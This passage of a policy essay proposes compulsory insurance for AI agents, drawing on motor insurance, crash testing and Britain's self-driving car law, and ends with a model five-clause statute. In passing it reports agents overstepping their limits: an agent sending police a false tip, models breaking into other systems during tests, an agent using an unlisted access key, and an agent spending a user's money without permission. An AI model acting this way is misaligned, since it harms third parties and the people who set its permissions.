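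A sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has pooled insurers' claims by make and model since the 1970s. A single insurer may see too few crashes involving a particular model to judge it, but with the pooled claims insurers can see which models produce the most injuries and the largest repair bills. They use these records to set premiums.

Crash tests gave insurers more direct influence. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019), the IIHS began them in 1995 with a frontal test, and by 2018, 77 percent of registered vehicles could be given a front crash rating. The IIHS publishes the results, buyers look them up, and manufacturers advertise the good ones. It has also added harder tests, including one in 2012 in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Many models did badly in that test, and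 their makers redesigned them.

Insurers also went to court. In 1977 the federal government ordered car makers to install passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves, starting with 1982 models. A new administration cancelled the order in 1981. Most manufacturers had planned to use automatic belts that owners could easily detach, and the regulator no longer expected these to save many lives. The large car insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had acted arbitrarily, in part because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and Congress later made front airbags compulsory from the late 1990s.

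The airbag case is good evidence that insurers can act for people who would never sue by themselves. No single motorist had enough at stake to challenge the regulator, but State Farm paid for thousands of injuries a year. The victory was slow, though, and it was possible only because the government had already written a safety standard that a court could restore.

### How much safer rollovers became, and why

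The risk of injury in a rollover is sometimes said to be 27 percent lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models. Rollovers are a useful test of what insurers achieved, because they cause about 35 percent of vehicle occupant deaths and the IIHS worked hard on them.

The figure is plausible. Engineers measure a roof's strength as a multiple of the vehicle's weight. NHTSA, the federal regulator of road safety, estimated that each extra multiple cuts the odds of severe injury by about 14 percent for people who stay inside the vehicle. Other research put the reduction for the same group at 16 percent. On NHTSA's estimate, two extra multiples would cut the odds by 26 percent, since 0.86 × 0.86 is about 0.74. The old federal minimum was 1.5 times the vehicle's weight, and since 2009 the IIHS has required 4 times for its top rating. Many older roofs exceeded the minimum, so the average gain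 was smaller than the full 2.5 multiples.

Figures for crashes of all kinds show a smaller improvement. Another NHTSA study found that the odds of severe injury were 1.15 times as high in 1995–2011 models as in 2012–2018 models, or about 13 percent lower in the newer ones. The two comparisons use different model years and different crashes, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the 27 percent figure. *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?* (Ji, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 899,273 people in American crashes from 2016 to 2024 and also found that injuries tend to be worse in older vehicles. But older cars differ from newer ones in wear and in who drives them, as well as in design.

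How much of the improvement insurers caused is harder to establish. Their best claim to credit is on roof strength, because earlier studies had cast doubt on whether stronger roofs protected people at all. In testimony to the Senate, the IIHS (2008) described a study of almost 23,000 rollovers of midsize sport utility vehicles (SUVs). After adjusting for the driver's age, the vehicle's stability and differences between states, the study found that stronger roofs were associated with fewer serious injuries by every measure of strength tested. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that the risk of serious injury was 39 to 57 percent lower in the SUVs with the strongest roofs than in those with the weakest.

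However, the regulator was already revising its own roof standard. In 2009 it doubled the minimum roof strength for most passenger vehicles from 1.5 to 3 times their weight, phased in over several years. The IIHS introduced its tougher rating the same year. Car makers designing the 2010–2016 models were therefore preparing for both, so a study comparing old models with new ones cannot separate their effects.

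Several other things changed in the same period:

- From September 2011, federal law required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Vehicles that have it are about half as likely to roll over in a single-vehicle crash. This prevents rollovers altogether, so a figure for injuries per rollover leaves out most of its benefit.
- Seat belts cut the odds of severe injury in a rollover by about 38 percent, on NHTSA's estimate. If more people wore belts in the later period, some of the credit belongs to them and to the states that made belts compulsory.
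- Manufacturers had lawsuits to fear. Tyre failures on Ford Explorers led to fatal rollovers, a vast recall in 2000 and hundreds of claims against Ford and the tyre maker Firestone.
- Buyers could see federal rollover ratings from 2001.

A vehicle's static stability is half the width between its wheels divided by the height of its centre of gravity, so low, wide vehicles score higher. According to NHTSA, the average for SUVs rose from 1.17 to 1.21 between the 2004 and 2013 models, while the average for pickup trucks fell from 1.21 to 1.18, even though the federal ratings covered both. SUVs had received most of the bad publicity, so public alarm may have influenced design more than the ratings did.

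Crash records can also reveal a danger that an official test misses. The IIHS told the regulator that the Jeep Grand Cherokee and the Toyota 4Runner had almost identical stability scores and the same two-star rating. Yet the Jeep had 27 fatal rollovers per million registered vehicles and the Toyota had 119. Part of that gap may come from the drivers. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that differences in who drives a vehicle, and where and how, complicate such comparisons.

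Insurers probably deserve some of the credit for making rollovers safer, but nobody has a sound way to estimate their share. NHTSA's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* (2015) reviews 26 federal standards for passenger vehicles, and any account of what insurers achieved has to allow for those as well. Insurers contributed most clearly by producing evidence that the regulator could use and by asking manufacturers for more than the law required.

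### What carries over to AI agents

Compulsory insurance got more victims paid, but there is no good evidence that it made roads safer by itself. Watching how people drove and sharing research on cars did more to improve safety. Insurers could do both for AI agents, but they would lack several advantages they had with cars.

| What motor insurers could rely on | Cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar accidents | Almost 23,000 rollovers of one class of vehicle | Few public incidents, of very different kinds |
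| Slow change in design | A model stays on the road for many years | The underlying model may change within months |
| A register | Number plates, owners' names and a count of vehicles in use | No general register or count |
| Repeatable tests | The same barrier for every car | Results depend on each deployer's tools and permissions |
| Buyers who want safety | The buyer is often the person at risk | The people at risk are often strangers |

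The register of insured vehicles is easy to overlook. The IIHS could compare the Jeep with the Toyota only because it knew how many of each were on the road. Cyera counted agent incidents without a matching count of agents in use. A law requiring deployers to declare their insured agents would supply part of that number, which may be one of the more useful things compulsory insurance could do for safety. The declaration would have to name the underlying model and its version, or nobody could trace a pattern of accidents to a developer.

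Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up a research body for agents, modeled on the IIHS, and to pool their incident records. They expect these records to go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. A motor insurer can learn from crashes that happened five years ago, since many of the same cars are still on the road. An insurer of agents would have to rely more on tests of the current system, much as a company hires security experts to try to break into its network. Trout and colleagues recommend such tests, but nobody has yet compared the scores with a long record of claims, the way the IIHS compared roof strength with real injuries.

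One advantage of fast change is that a developer that learns of a dangerous fault in an agent can correct it for every customer in a day, although an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as the online retailer found. Improvements in cars spread more slowly because people keep their cars for so long. This is partly why it took 23 years from the first IIHS crash test until three-quarters of vehicles on the road had a rating.

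The last row of the table may describe the hardest problem. Crash ratings worked in large part because people want to survive their own accidents. Buyers have less reason to care how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and the retailer likewise has less reason to care about a stranger whose bank details its agent might leak. If an institute published safety ratings for refund agents, the retailer might ignore them and buy the cheapest agent. It would take the ratings more seriously if a poor one added $10,000 to a premium it was legally required to pay. Insurers may therefore need compulsory cover to influence the design of agents, even though car insurers could influence design without it.

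## Choosing who must carry the insurance

A higher premium can deter a retailer from using a dangerous refund agent only if the retailer pays it. The proposal therefore requires deployers to carry the insurance. A legislator could instead require developers to carry it, or both.

The party that would be liable for the harm should normally have to carry the insurance, because a liability policy pays only when its holder owes damages. Deciding who must carry it therefore also means deciding who should be liable. That choice depends on who can prevent the harm cheaply, who controls how much work the agent does, who can pay damages, and whom a victim can identify.

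### What each party controls

The online retailer gave its refund agent access to bank details and let it approve, on its own, refunds of up to $500. The software firm and the AI company did not make those choices, and they would struggle to police such choices across thousands of customers. The retailer also decides how many refunds the agent handles. If the retailer has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to use the agent less where the risk outweighs the savings. A liable developer would pass the cost on in its prices, but if it charged all its customers the same rate for computing, firms that use agents to draft newsletters would subsidize firms that use them to move money.

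However, the retailer could not have fixed the update that mixed up its customer records. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) alone control design, training data and testing. It adds that these developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix a model.

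The large AI company has money, but the software firm that built the refund agent may be no richer than the retailer, so a statute that bound "the developer" would have to specify which of the two it meant. Victims can usually identify the deployer more easily than the developer. The retailer's customers know where they shopped and have probably never heard of the software firm. But if a stranger's agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may not be able to identify either the deployer or the developer.

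### An example with two precautions

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same agent, and each can expect it to do $100,000 of harm to other people in a year. (All these figures are invented.) A deployer can have a person approve large payments, which costs $20,000 and halves the harm. The developer can fix a weakness in the model, which also halves the harm and costs $1 million in total. If each precaution halves whatever harm the other leaves, there are four possible results:

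| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Approval only | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Model fix only | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million |
| Both | $21 million | $25 million | $46 million |

Both precautions are worth taking, because each prevents more harm than it costs even when the other is already in place. Approval then prevents $25,000 of harm per deployer at a cost of $20,000, and the fix prevents $25 million of harm at a cost of $1 million.

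If only deployers are liable, they introduce approval, but the developer gains nothing by fixing the model. The total cost is then $70 million, $24 million more than necessary. Deployers could solve this themselves if they knew about the fix. Each would pay up to $25,000 for it, so 40 deployers could cover its cost. But a deployer may be unable to tell a fixed model from an unfixed one, and if the developer updates the model for everyone at once, each deployer can wait for the others to pay.

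Insurers could make this easier. An insurer that covered 300 of the deployers would save $7.5 million a year in claims if the developer fixed the model. Unlike a small retailer acting alone, it could afford to test the model itself and could offer a discount to policyholders that used the fixed version.

Recovery from the developer also works, even if insurers recover only a small share of what they pay out. If they recovered just over 4 percent, the developer would save money by making the fix, because 4 percent of $25 million is $1 million. But if insurers always recovered half of every payout and lowered premiums to match, approval would save a deployer only $12,500, so the deployer would stop paying $20,000 for it. In this example, a fixed share secures both precautions only if it is between 4 and 20 percent.

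Recovery based on fault avoids that problem. A developer would have to pay only if it skipped the fix. Deployers would bear all the remaining harm, so they would keep approving large payments. This is a good reason for the proposal to let insurers recover only when the developer was at fault or its product was defective, provided that courts can recognize a missing fix as a fault.

If only the developer is liable, it makes the fix and the deployers stop approving payments. The total is $51 million, much closer to the best result, but only because the fix in this example is so cheap. The developer could also build an approval step into the agent, or give a discount to customers who used one, but it would still have trouble telling whether anyone read the requests before approving them.

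Making both liable would give both a reason to act. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from either party, and the two then divide the cost. How they divide it matters as much as the share that insurers recover. Covering the one risk also takes two policies, and each insurer has to allow for the chance that it will pay the entire claim. Faure and Li object to requiring every party that might be liable to insure, because this adds these costs unnecessarily.

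A regulator could check for both kinds of failure after the law took effect. If insurers charged deployers the same premium whichever model they used, and rarely recovered money from developers, deployer liability would not be affecting the people who could fix the model. Under developer liability, the warning sign would be that deployers were removing approval steps or giving their agents wider permissions.

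### What the law requires now

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the discount because its rules required passengers to apply before the trip. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

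Moffatt could claim from the company he had dealt with, without needing to know who built the chatbot. But the ruling is a narrow precedent. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a more careful deployer might have won. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case did not settle whether the airline could recover what it paid from a supplier.

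In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Other operators would have been liable only if they were at fault. The Parliament defined "operator" to include both the business that ran a system and a company that continuously supplied the data and technical support behind it, so the law would have come close to requiring both deployers and developers to insure. It would also have made a system's operators jointly and severally liable.

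In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault but did not require insurance. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A deployer's liability in the European Union therefore still depends mostly on national law, although a revised Product Liability Directive will cover defective software.

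News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention any law that requires insurance specifically for AI agents, though a rule limited to one state or industry could easily have gone unreported. Self-driving vehicles are the closest case. Faure and Li note that ordinary motor law in most legal systems already requires insurance for them. California also puts a duty on developers by requiring manufacturers to show $5 million in insurance or other security before they test self-driving cars on public roads.

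### The American dispute

The US argument over who should pay grew much more heated in autumn 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that the government would not shield AI companies from liability, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

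The existing liability law that Bessent prefers to new rules may not apply to developers. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted alone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and nobody would be liable.

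Members of Congress have offered several answers:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
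- Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported. Developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

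The AI LEAD Act would fit badly with a rule that the deployer's insurer pays first. The deployer could leave the case whenever there was a rich developer to sue, and its insurer would presumably leave too. The victim would then face the dispute that the insurer-pays-first rule is meant to avoid. A legislator who wanted both would have to keep the insurer's duty to pay separate from the deployer's right to have the claim dismissed.

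In November, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Disclosure is a difficulty for any scheme that relies on claims, because a company that has to pay for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer.

The incidents behind the dispute do little to settle it. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and had tried to fill in visa applications, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Anthropic both built and ran the agent. The same was true of the companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. A company that is both developer and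 deployer would have to insure under any of the three designs.

### The case for binding frontier developers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that frontier developers carry the insurance. The largest harms an AI system might cause far exceed the liquidation value of a developer's assets, so even these companies are judgment-proof against them. Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at stake too, giving the insurer a reason to assess the developer honestly and keep monitoring it.

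Under this plan, a policy would cover a developer's whole operation, not just one model. A major training run, or a decision to release a model for anyone to download, would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk. Weil thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford the premiums. The plan would also be more practical than a duty on deployers, because a regulator would have only a few companies to check.

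Insurance adds only as much money as insurers are willing to risk, which weakens the argument about assets. Consider a hypothetical developer that has $50 billion victims could collect and can buy at most $1 billion of cover. In a disaster that did $200 billion of harm, insurance would raise the money available from $50 billion to $51 billion, which hardly changes what the developer has at stake. Weil accepts that no private insurer could pay for the most extreme catastrophes and would use other measures for those.

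Insurance would matter more for a developer with few assets for victims to claim. Much of an AI company's value depends on expected profits, which could vanish after a disaster. But insurance is hard to buy here too. Trout (2026) reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover because the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the companies already faced deterred insurers. Trout did the research before joining an insurer of AI agents. The best reason to require the richest developers to insure may therefore be the insurer's scrutiny, which could be valuable even if insurance supplied only a small part of the money available to victims.

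Some campaigners want developers to be liable but do not ask for insurance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deployers would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would void contracts that made a deployer reimburse the developer. Any law binding developers would need such a rule, because the cost would otherwise return to the deployer. The bill does not require anyone to insure, so victims could collect only what the developer had. It would also not help the retailer's customers, whose $1.2 million loss is far too small to qualify.

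Kahn warns that strict liability for developers might not work and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second effect seems plausible, because an AI company that had to pay for a retailer's mistakes might prefer to run the refund service itself so that it could control the permissions.

### Putting all the liability on one party

Nuclear law generally makes the operator of a plant solely liable for an accident, so victims cannot sue the company that supplied the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. It spares victims from working out who was at fault and suppliers from buying cover for the same accident. Trout favours a similarly clear rule for AI catastrophes, with no need to prove negligence. Insurers could then concentrate on reducing harm and spend less effort on shifting blame.

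Trout's other precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' inspectors and safety engineers probably contributed, but machinery and working practices also changed in that period, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from the liability rule.

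Both precedents support binding deployers more than developers, because the employer put the machines to work and the operator ran the reactor. But an electricity company that buys a reactor can hire engineers to examine it and bargain with the supplier for years, whereas a small retailer usually accepts an AI company's standard terms. If the law put all the liability on deployers and didn't let them recover money from developers, the result would probably be the $70 million outcome in the example, and the model would not be fixed.

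Faure and Li propose a less drastic version, based on motor insurance. The law would require only the party that controls the activity to insure, but the other parties would remain liable, so the insurer could recover from them.

This design seems the best for everyday accidents. The party that sets the agent's permissions pays the premium, and the developer still has a reason to fix the model. The design does not deal with harm far above a deployer's policy limit, and Weil makes a good case for giving frontier developers a separate duty to insure against that harm. The two duties would overlap less if the developer's policy paid only for losses above the deployer's limit.

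### Individuals and freely downloadable models

Some deployers are individuals. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, according to Haykel. The reporter had given it the task and logged it into his grocery account, which would make him the deployer. Making every such user buy a policy would be excessive. When a company runs an agent on its own computers for customers, a statute could require the company to insure all those customers together, much as a car rental firm insures its fleet.

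That solution is not available when people download a model and run it themselves. Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper downloads a free model and lets it pay bills for 30 clients. The developer may be a university group, a foreign company or a start-up that has since closed, and someone else may have modified the model before the bookkeeper downloaded it. If the agent pays $400,000 to a fraudster, the bookkeeper's insurer may have nobody to recover from. The insurer would have to price the policy as if it would bear the whole loss, so insuring such an agent could cost more than insuring one built on a solvent developer's model.

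The fix in the earlier example would also be harder to achieve with a downloaded model. The developer cannot repair every copy, because each user has to install the new version. If 400 of the 1,000 deployers installed it, the fix would still save $10 million at a cost of $1 million. But a developer that gives the model away has no sales revenue to cover that cost, and it may not know who its users are.

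A legislator could make the original developer liable anyway. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests considering strict liability for malicious use of openly released models, since companies cannot regain control of them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold frontier developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after such a release. This would make a large company think harder before releasing a dangerous model, but victims could still be left without a defendant able to pay. Kahn warns that strict liability could also reduce development of open models, which would be a serious loss if most of them did little harm.

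For ordinary losses, that leaves the deployer as the only practical party to insure. The law could reasonably require the bookkeeper to have cover, because the agent controls other people's money, but it should exempt a hobbyist whose agent sorts family photographs. Some people will ignore the duty to insure, and a regulator may never learn that they are running an agent. Faure and Li suggest that a guarantee fund may have to pay when a victim cannot identify which AI system caused the damage. A fund for agents could also pay the victims of uninsured deployers, as motor funds do, but careful deployers would probably pay for it through their premiums.

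## Writing the rule that the insurer pays first

Requiring deployers to insure does not by itself get victims paid quickly, because an ordinary liability insurer can wait until someone establishes that its policyholder owes money. Britain already has a rule for self-driving cars that makes the insurer directly liable. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* sets it out in eight sections, with most of the rule in the first four. Those four are a good starting point for a rule on agents, although nearly all of their key terms would have to be replaced.

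### The first four sections

Section 1 requires the transport secretary to publish a list of vehicles that, in the secretary's opinion, can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so. Only a listed vehicle counts as automated. Goudkamp points out in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that a wrongly listed car still counts, and that a car that plainly drives itself does not count until it is listed.

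Section 2 makes the insurer liable when a listed vehicle wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself. A vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The insurer must pay even if nobody was at fault, so the section changes the liability rule as well as the order of payment. It covers death, injury and damage to property, except for the car itself, goods the car carries for payment, and property in the insured person's custody. Liability for property damage is capped at £1.2 million per accident. Public bodies that are exempt from motor insurance pay for the damage themselves.

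Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly to blame. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in switching on self-driving at the wrong time.

Under section 4, a policy may exclude an owner's own injuries if the owner altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay third parties, but can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

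### From crash to payment

Suppose a car hits a cyclist in Leeds, breaks her leg and wrecks her bicycle. Her losses come to £62,000. (The crash and its figures are invented.)

If a person was driving, the claimant has to show that the driver was negligent. This is usually easy, because British courts expect even a learner to drive like a competent motorist. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that insurers settle most of these claims before trial and that those that reach court rarely need expert witnesses.

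If the car was driving itself, she has no driver to blame. Without the Act, she would have to work out which of several companies was responsible for the fault and pay experts to prove it. Morgan considers such claims unworkable for the small sums at stake in most road accidents.

Under the Act she claims from the car's insurer. She must show that the car was on the list, that it was driving itself, and that it helped cause her injuries. If she was riding without lights, a court might cut her award by a quarter, to £46,500. If the owner had ignored a critical update, her award would not change. Once her claim is settled, the insurer can claim against the manufacturer under section 5.

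She may find it hard to show that the car was driving itself. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for accident victims, complained in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a victim has no way to know which mode the car was in. APIL wants the law to presume that the car was driving itself if whoever holds the data on this fails to disclose it. The Act does not require anyone to record or share that data, and it sets no deadline for the insurer to pay.

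### Criticism of the Act

Goudkamp objects that the Act favours some victims over others by luck. A pedestrian must prove fault if hit by an ordinary car but not if hit by a self-driving one. The Act even seems to let a bystander claim for the psychological harm of watching a stranger's accident, a claim the law would refuse if a person had been driving. Goudkamp found no sign that Parliament had considered whether this made sense.

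He also calls the rules on the victim's own carelessness "nothing short of an embarrassment". A court must reduce the award as if the victim had sued someone other than the insurer, but the Act doesn't identify that person, who may not exist. A simpler option would be for the court to look only at how far the victim fell short of reasonable care. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, preferred to wait for real cases before changing anything.

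Morgan argues that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as dangerous as the old one. Applying strict liability only to self-driving cars makes them more expensive to use, even if they are as safe as other cars.

The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a firm's clerks do $100,000 of harm to clients in a year, but only 60 percent of it results from negligence, so the firm owes $60,000. An agent doing the same work would do $80,000 of harm, and its insurer would owe all of it. The agent is safer but would add $20,000 more to the firm's costs. The distortion is probably smaller for cars, because courts already hold drivers to a standard close to strict liability. Morgan suggests that strict liability for human drivers might be the fairest solution. Extending it to every office clerk would be a much bigger reform.

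Morgan also argues that the Act makes insurers indirect regulators of self-driving cars, although Parliament never stated this aim. Insurers can charge more for models that crash more often, and they can afford to sue a manufacturer when an injured cyclist cannot. He sees this mainly as a strength. But it also gives private companies power over owners, and he thinks section 4 is too harsh on someone who missed an update because the car was in a garage with no signal.

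The main argument for the Act is that it compensates victims quickly. Product liability claims in Britain are expensive and seldom succeed, and a victim who can claim directly from an insurer doesn't have to bring one. This is a good reason to drop the need to prove fault, which takes much of the time and money, but it doesn't explain why other accident victims should have to wait. Goudkamp notes that the government considered having all injured people claim on their own insurance, but decided this would be too disruptive and costly.

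Insurers do not yet have much certainty about who pays under the Act, though supporters can also argue that it gives everyone that certainty. A managing director quoted by Insurance Times (2025) said it was impossible to work out fully how the cover would operate until detailed legislation was in place.

### A rule that no claim has tested

Part 1 of the 2018 Act came into force on 21 April 2021. In May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still had no vehicles on it. Section 2 applies only to listed vehicles, so no accident before then could have led to a claim under it.

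The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a system for authorising vehicles and supervising the companies behind them. Morgan, writing when the Act was still a bill, said it would replace the section 1 list with the new authorisations and leave the rest of the insurance rule alone. The law firm Jones Day expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027 (*Driverless vehicles on British roads*, 2026). Until then, companies that want to run pilots without a safety driver must get their vehicles onto the section 1 list. The government's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), also requires them to hold insurance that covers section 2.

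A legislator who copies the British rule has no record of payments or disputes to learn from. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on May 15, 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve instead started London's first paid robotaxi rides in September under ordinary private hire rules, with a human driver who is legally responsible throughout. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee wrote in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that Europe still had no fully driverless passenger services.

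### Replacing the official list

A list of approved products would work badly for agents because the danger depends on an agent's permissions as well as the product. The government would also have to judge whether each listed agent was safe, and a company could build an unlisted one in an afternoon.

The 2024 Act's public register is a better model. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, every authorised vehicle will need a company that takes responsibility for how it drives, and the register will name that company. The authorisation will also specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. A register of agents could list each agent's deployer, insurer, job and permissions. The statute would list only the permissions that require insurance, such as moving other people's money.

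A victim's claim should not depend on whether the deployer listed the agent's permissions correctly. No deployer would have listed the access key that the PocketOS agent found and used. A policy that covered only listed permissions would not pay when an agent did something its deployer had never expected. Under the rule in Section 4, the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from a policyholder that broke the terms.

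The rest of section 4 fits AI agents less well. Deployers change their agents' instructions and tools all the time, so nearly all of them would breach a ban on alterations. An update can also cause the accident, as it did for the retailer.

### When a person approves step three of ten

Suppose an agent handles a supplier's invoice in ten steps. At step three it asks a clerk to approve a new bank account, and at step ten it sends the payment. If the money goes to a thief, was the agent acting by itself?

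Under the British definition, the insurer could argue that a person was monitoring the agent, and the victim would then have to prove that the clerk was negligent. Goudkamp found the same gap for cars. If a car still needs monitoring and its technology fails too suddenly for the driver to react, an injured pedestrian has no claim under the Act and none against the driver, who did nothing wrong. The gap would be wider for agents, because many businesses keep a person somewhere in the process.

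The handover from machine to human is easier to recognise in a car than in an AI agent's work. An international rule on automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to take control, and APIL wants the automated system to remain responsible until the handover is confirmed. In the British pilots, remote staff may only advise the car. A clerk who handles an agent's requests never takes over the whole job and may see only one of its ten steps. At 200 requests an hour, the clerk has 18 seconds for each, which is enough time to click a button but not to telephone the supplier.

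The simplest solution is to make the clerk's approval irrelevant to the victim's claim. Motor law already requires one policy to cover both the driver and the self-driving car, which stops two insurers from blaming each other. A rule for agents could go further and have the insurer owe the same amount whether the agent or the clerk made the mistake. The insurer would then pay for some human errors, and premiums would have to reflect that. The rule should apply only if the agent chose or carried out the harmful action. If the agent only drafted a payment that the clerk then made herself, ordinary law would apply.

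The rule should also cover harm that appears after the agent has stopped. Goudkamp thinks a self-driving car that parks itself in a dangerous place probably falls outside the Act, because it is no longer operating when someone hits it. An agent could likewise post a file of bank details on a public page and finish its task weeks before a thief finds the file.

### When the agent did as instructed

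The 2018 Act does not define "accident". Goudkamp asks whether the word covers a car programmed to hit a pedestrian if that is the only way to save its passengers, and Morgan asks whether it covers a car that a hacker has turned into a weapon. Such cases are rare on the road, but an agent can easily do harm by following its instructions. If a manager tells an agent to delete inactive accounts, for example, it might delete those of customers who order only at Christmas, causing a loss the manager did not intend.

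For AI agents, the insurer's duty to pay should depend on whether the deployer intended the harm. If an outsider tricks the agent into causing harm, the insurer should pay the victim. If the deployer uses its agent to rob customers, the insurer should not have to pay, because otherwise a swindler could buy a policy and leave honest policyholders with the bill. Some victims of fraud would then go uncompensated, so the insurer should have to prove intent.

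### Which losses count

The British list leaves out purely financial losses and has an exception for property in the insured person's custody. That exception is reasonable for a suitcase in a car but would be a serious problem for agents, which often handle things their deployers hold for other people.

| Loss to someone other than the deployer | 2018 Act | Suggested minimum for agents |
|---|---|---|
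| Death or injury | Covered | Covered |
| Damage to property | Covered up to £1.2 million, except property the insured holds | Covered, including property the deployer holds for others |
| Money the agent pays to the wrong person | Not covered | Covered |
| Lost or damaged data | Probably not covered | Cost of restoring it |
| Leaked private information | Not covered | Money stolen as a result, and the cost of preventing theft |
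| Defamation | Not covered | Left to ordinary law |
| Lost profits on their own | Not covered | Left to ordinary law |

The suggested minimum covers money losses that a bank statement or a repair bill can prove. It leaves out defamation and lost profits, which are much harder to measure and can lead to very large claims, as in Wolf River's suit against Google. An insurer that had to pay such claims without proof of fault might refuse to sell the policy. Leaving them out would hurt victims, who could still sue but would have to meet the usual legal tests.

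### A minimum rule in plain words

A workable statute might contain these five clauses. The time limits are suggestions.

1. A business must register before it gives an agent any permission on the statutory list. The entry names the business as deployer, its insurer, the agent's job and the underlying model.
2. The entry states what the agent may do and any limits, such as a maximum payment. If the agent exceeds them, or the entry is wrong, the insurer still pays the victim and may recover from a deployer that broke the policy's terms.
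3. The insurer is liable, up to the policy limit, if an action that the agent chose or carried out helped to cause a covered loss to someone else. Nobody has to prove fault, and a person's approval of any step makes no difference. The insurer owes nothing if it proves that the deployer intended the harm. It may reduce the payment only to reflect the victim's own lack of reasonable care.
4. The insurer pays within 30 days of receiving proof of the loss, or gives written reasons for refusing. It may not delay because it is in dispute with a developer.
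5. The deployer keeps a record of the agent's instructions, actions and approvals for four years, somewhere the agent cannot alter it, and until any claim has ended. The deployer tells its insurer and any known victims promptly when something goes wrong. Victims may see the parts that concern them. If the record is missing, the law presumes that the agent caused the loss, and the insurer may recover from the deployer.

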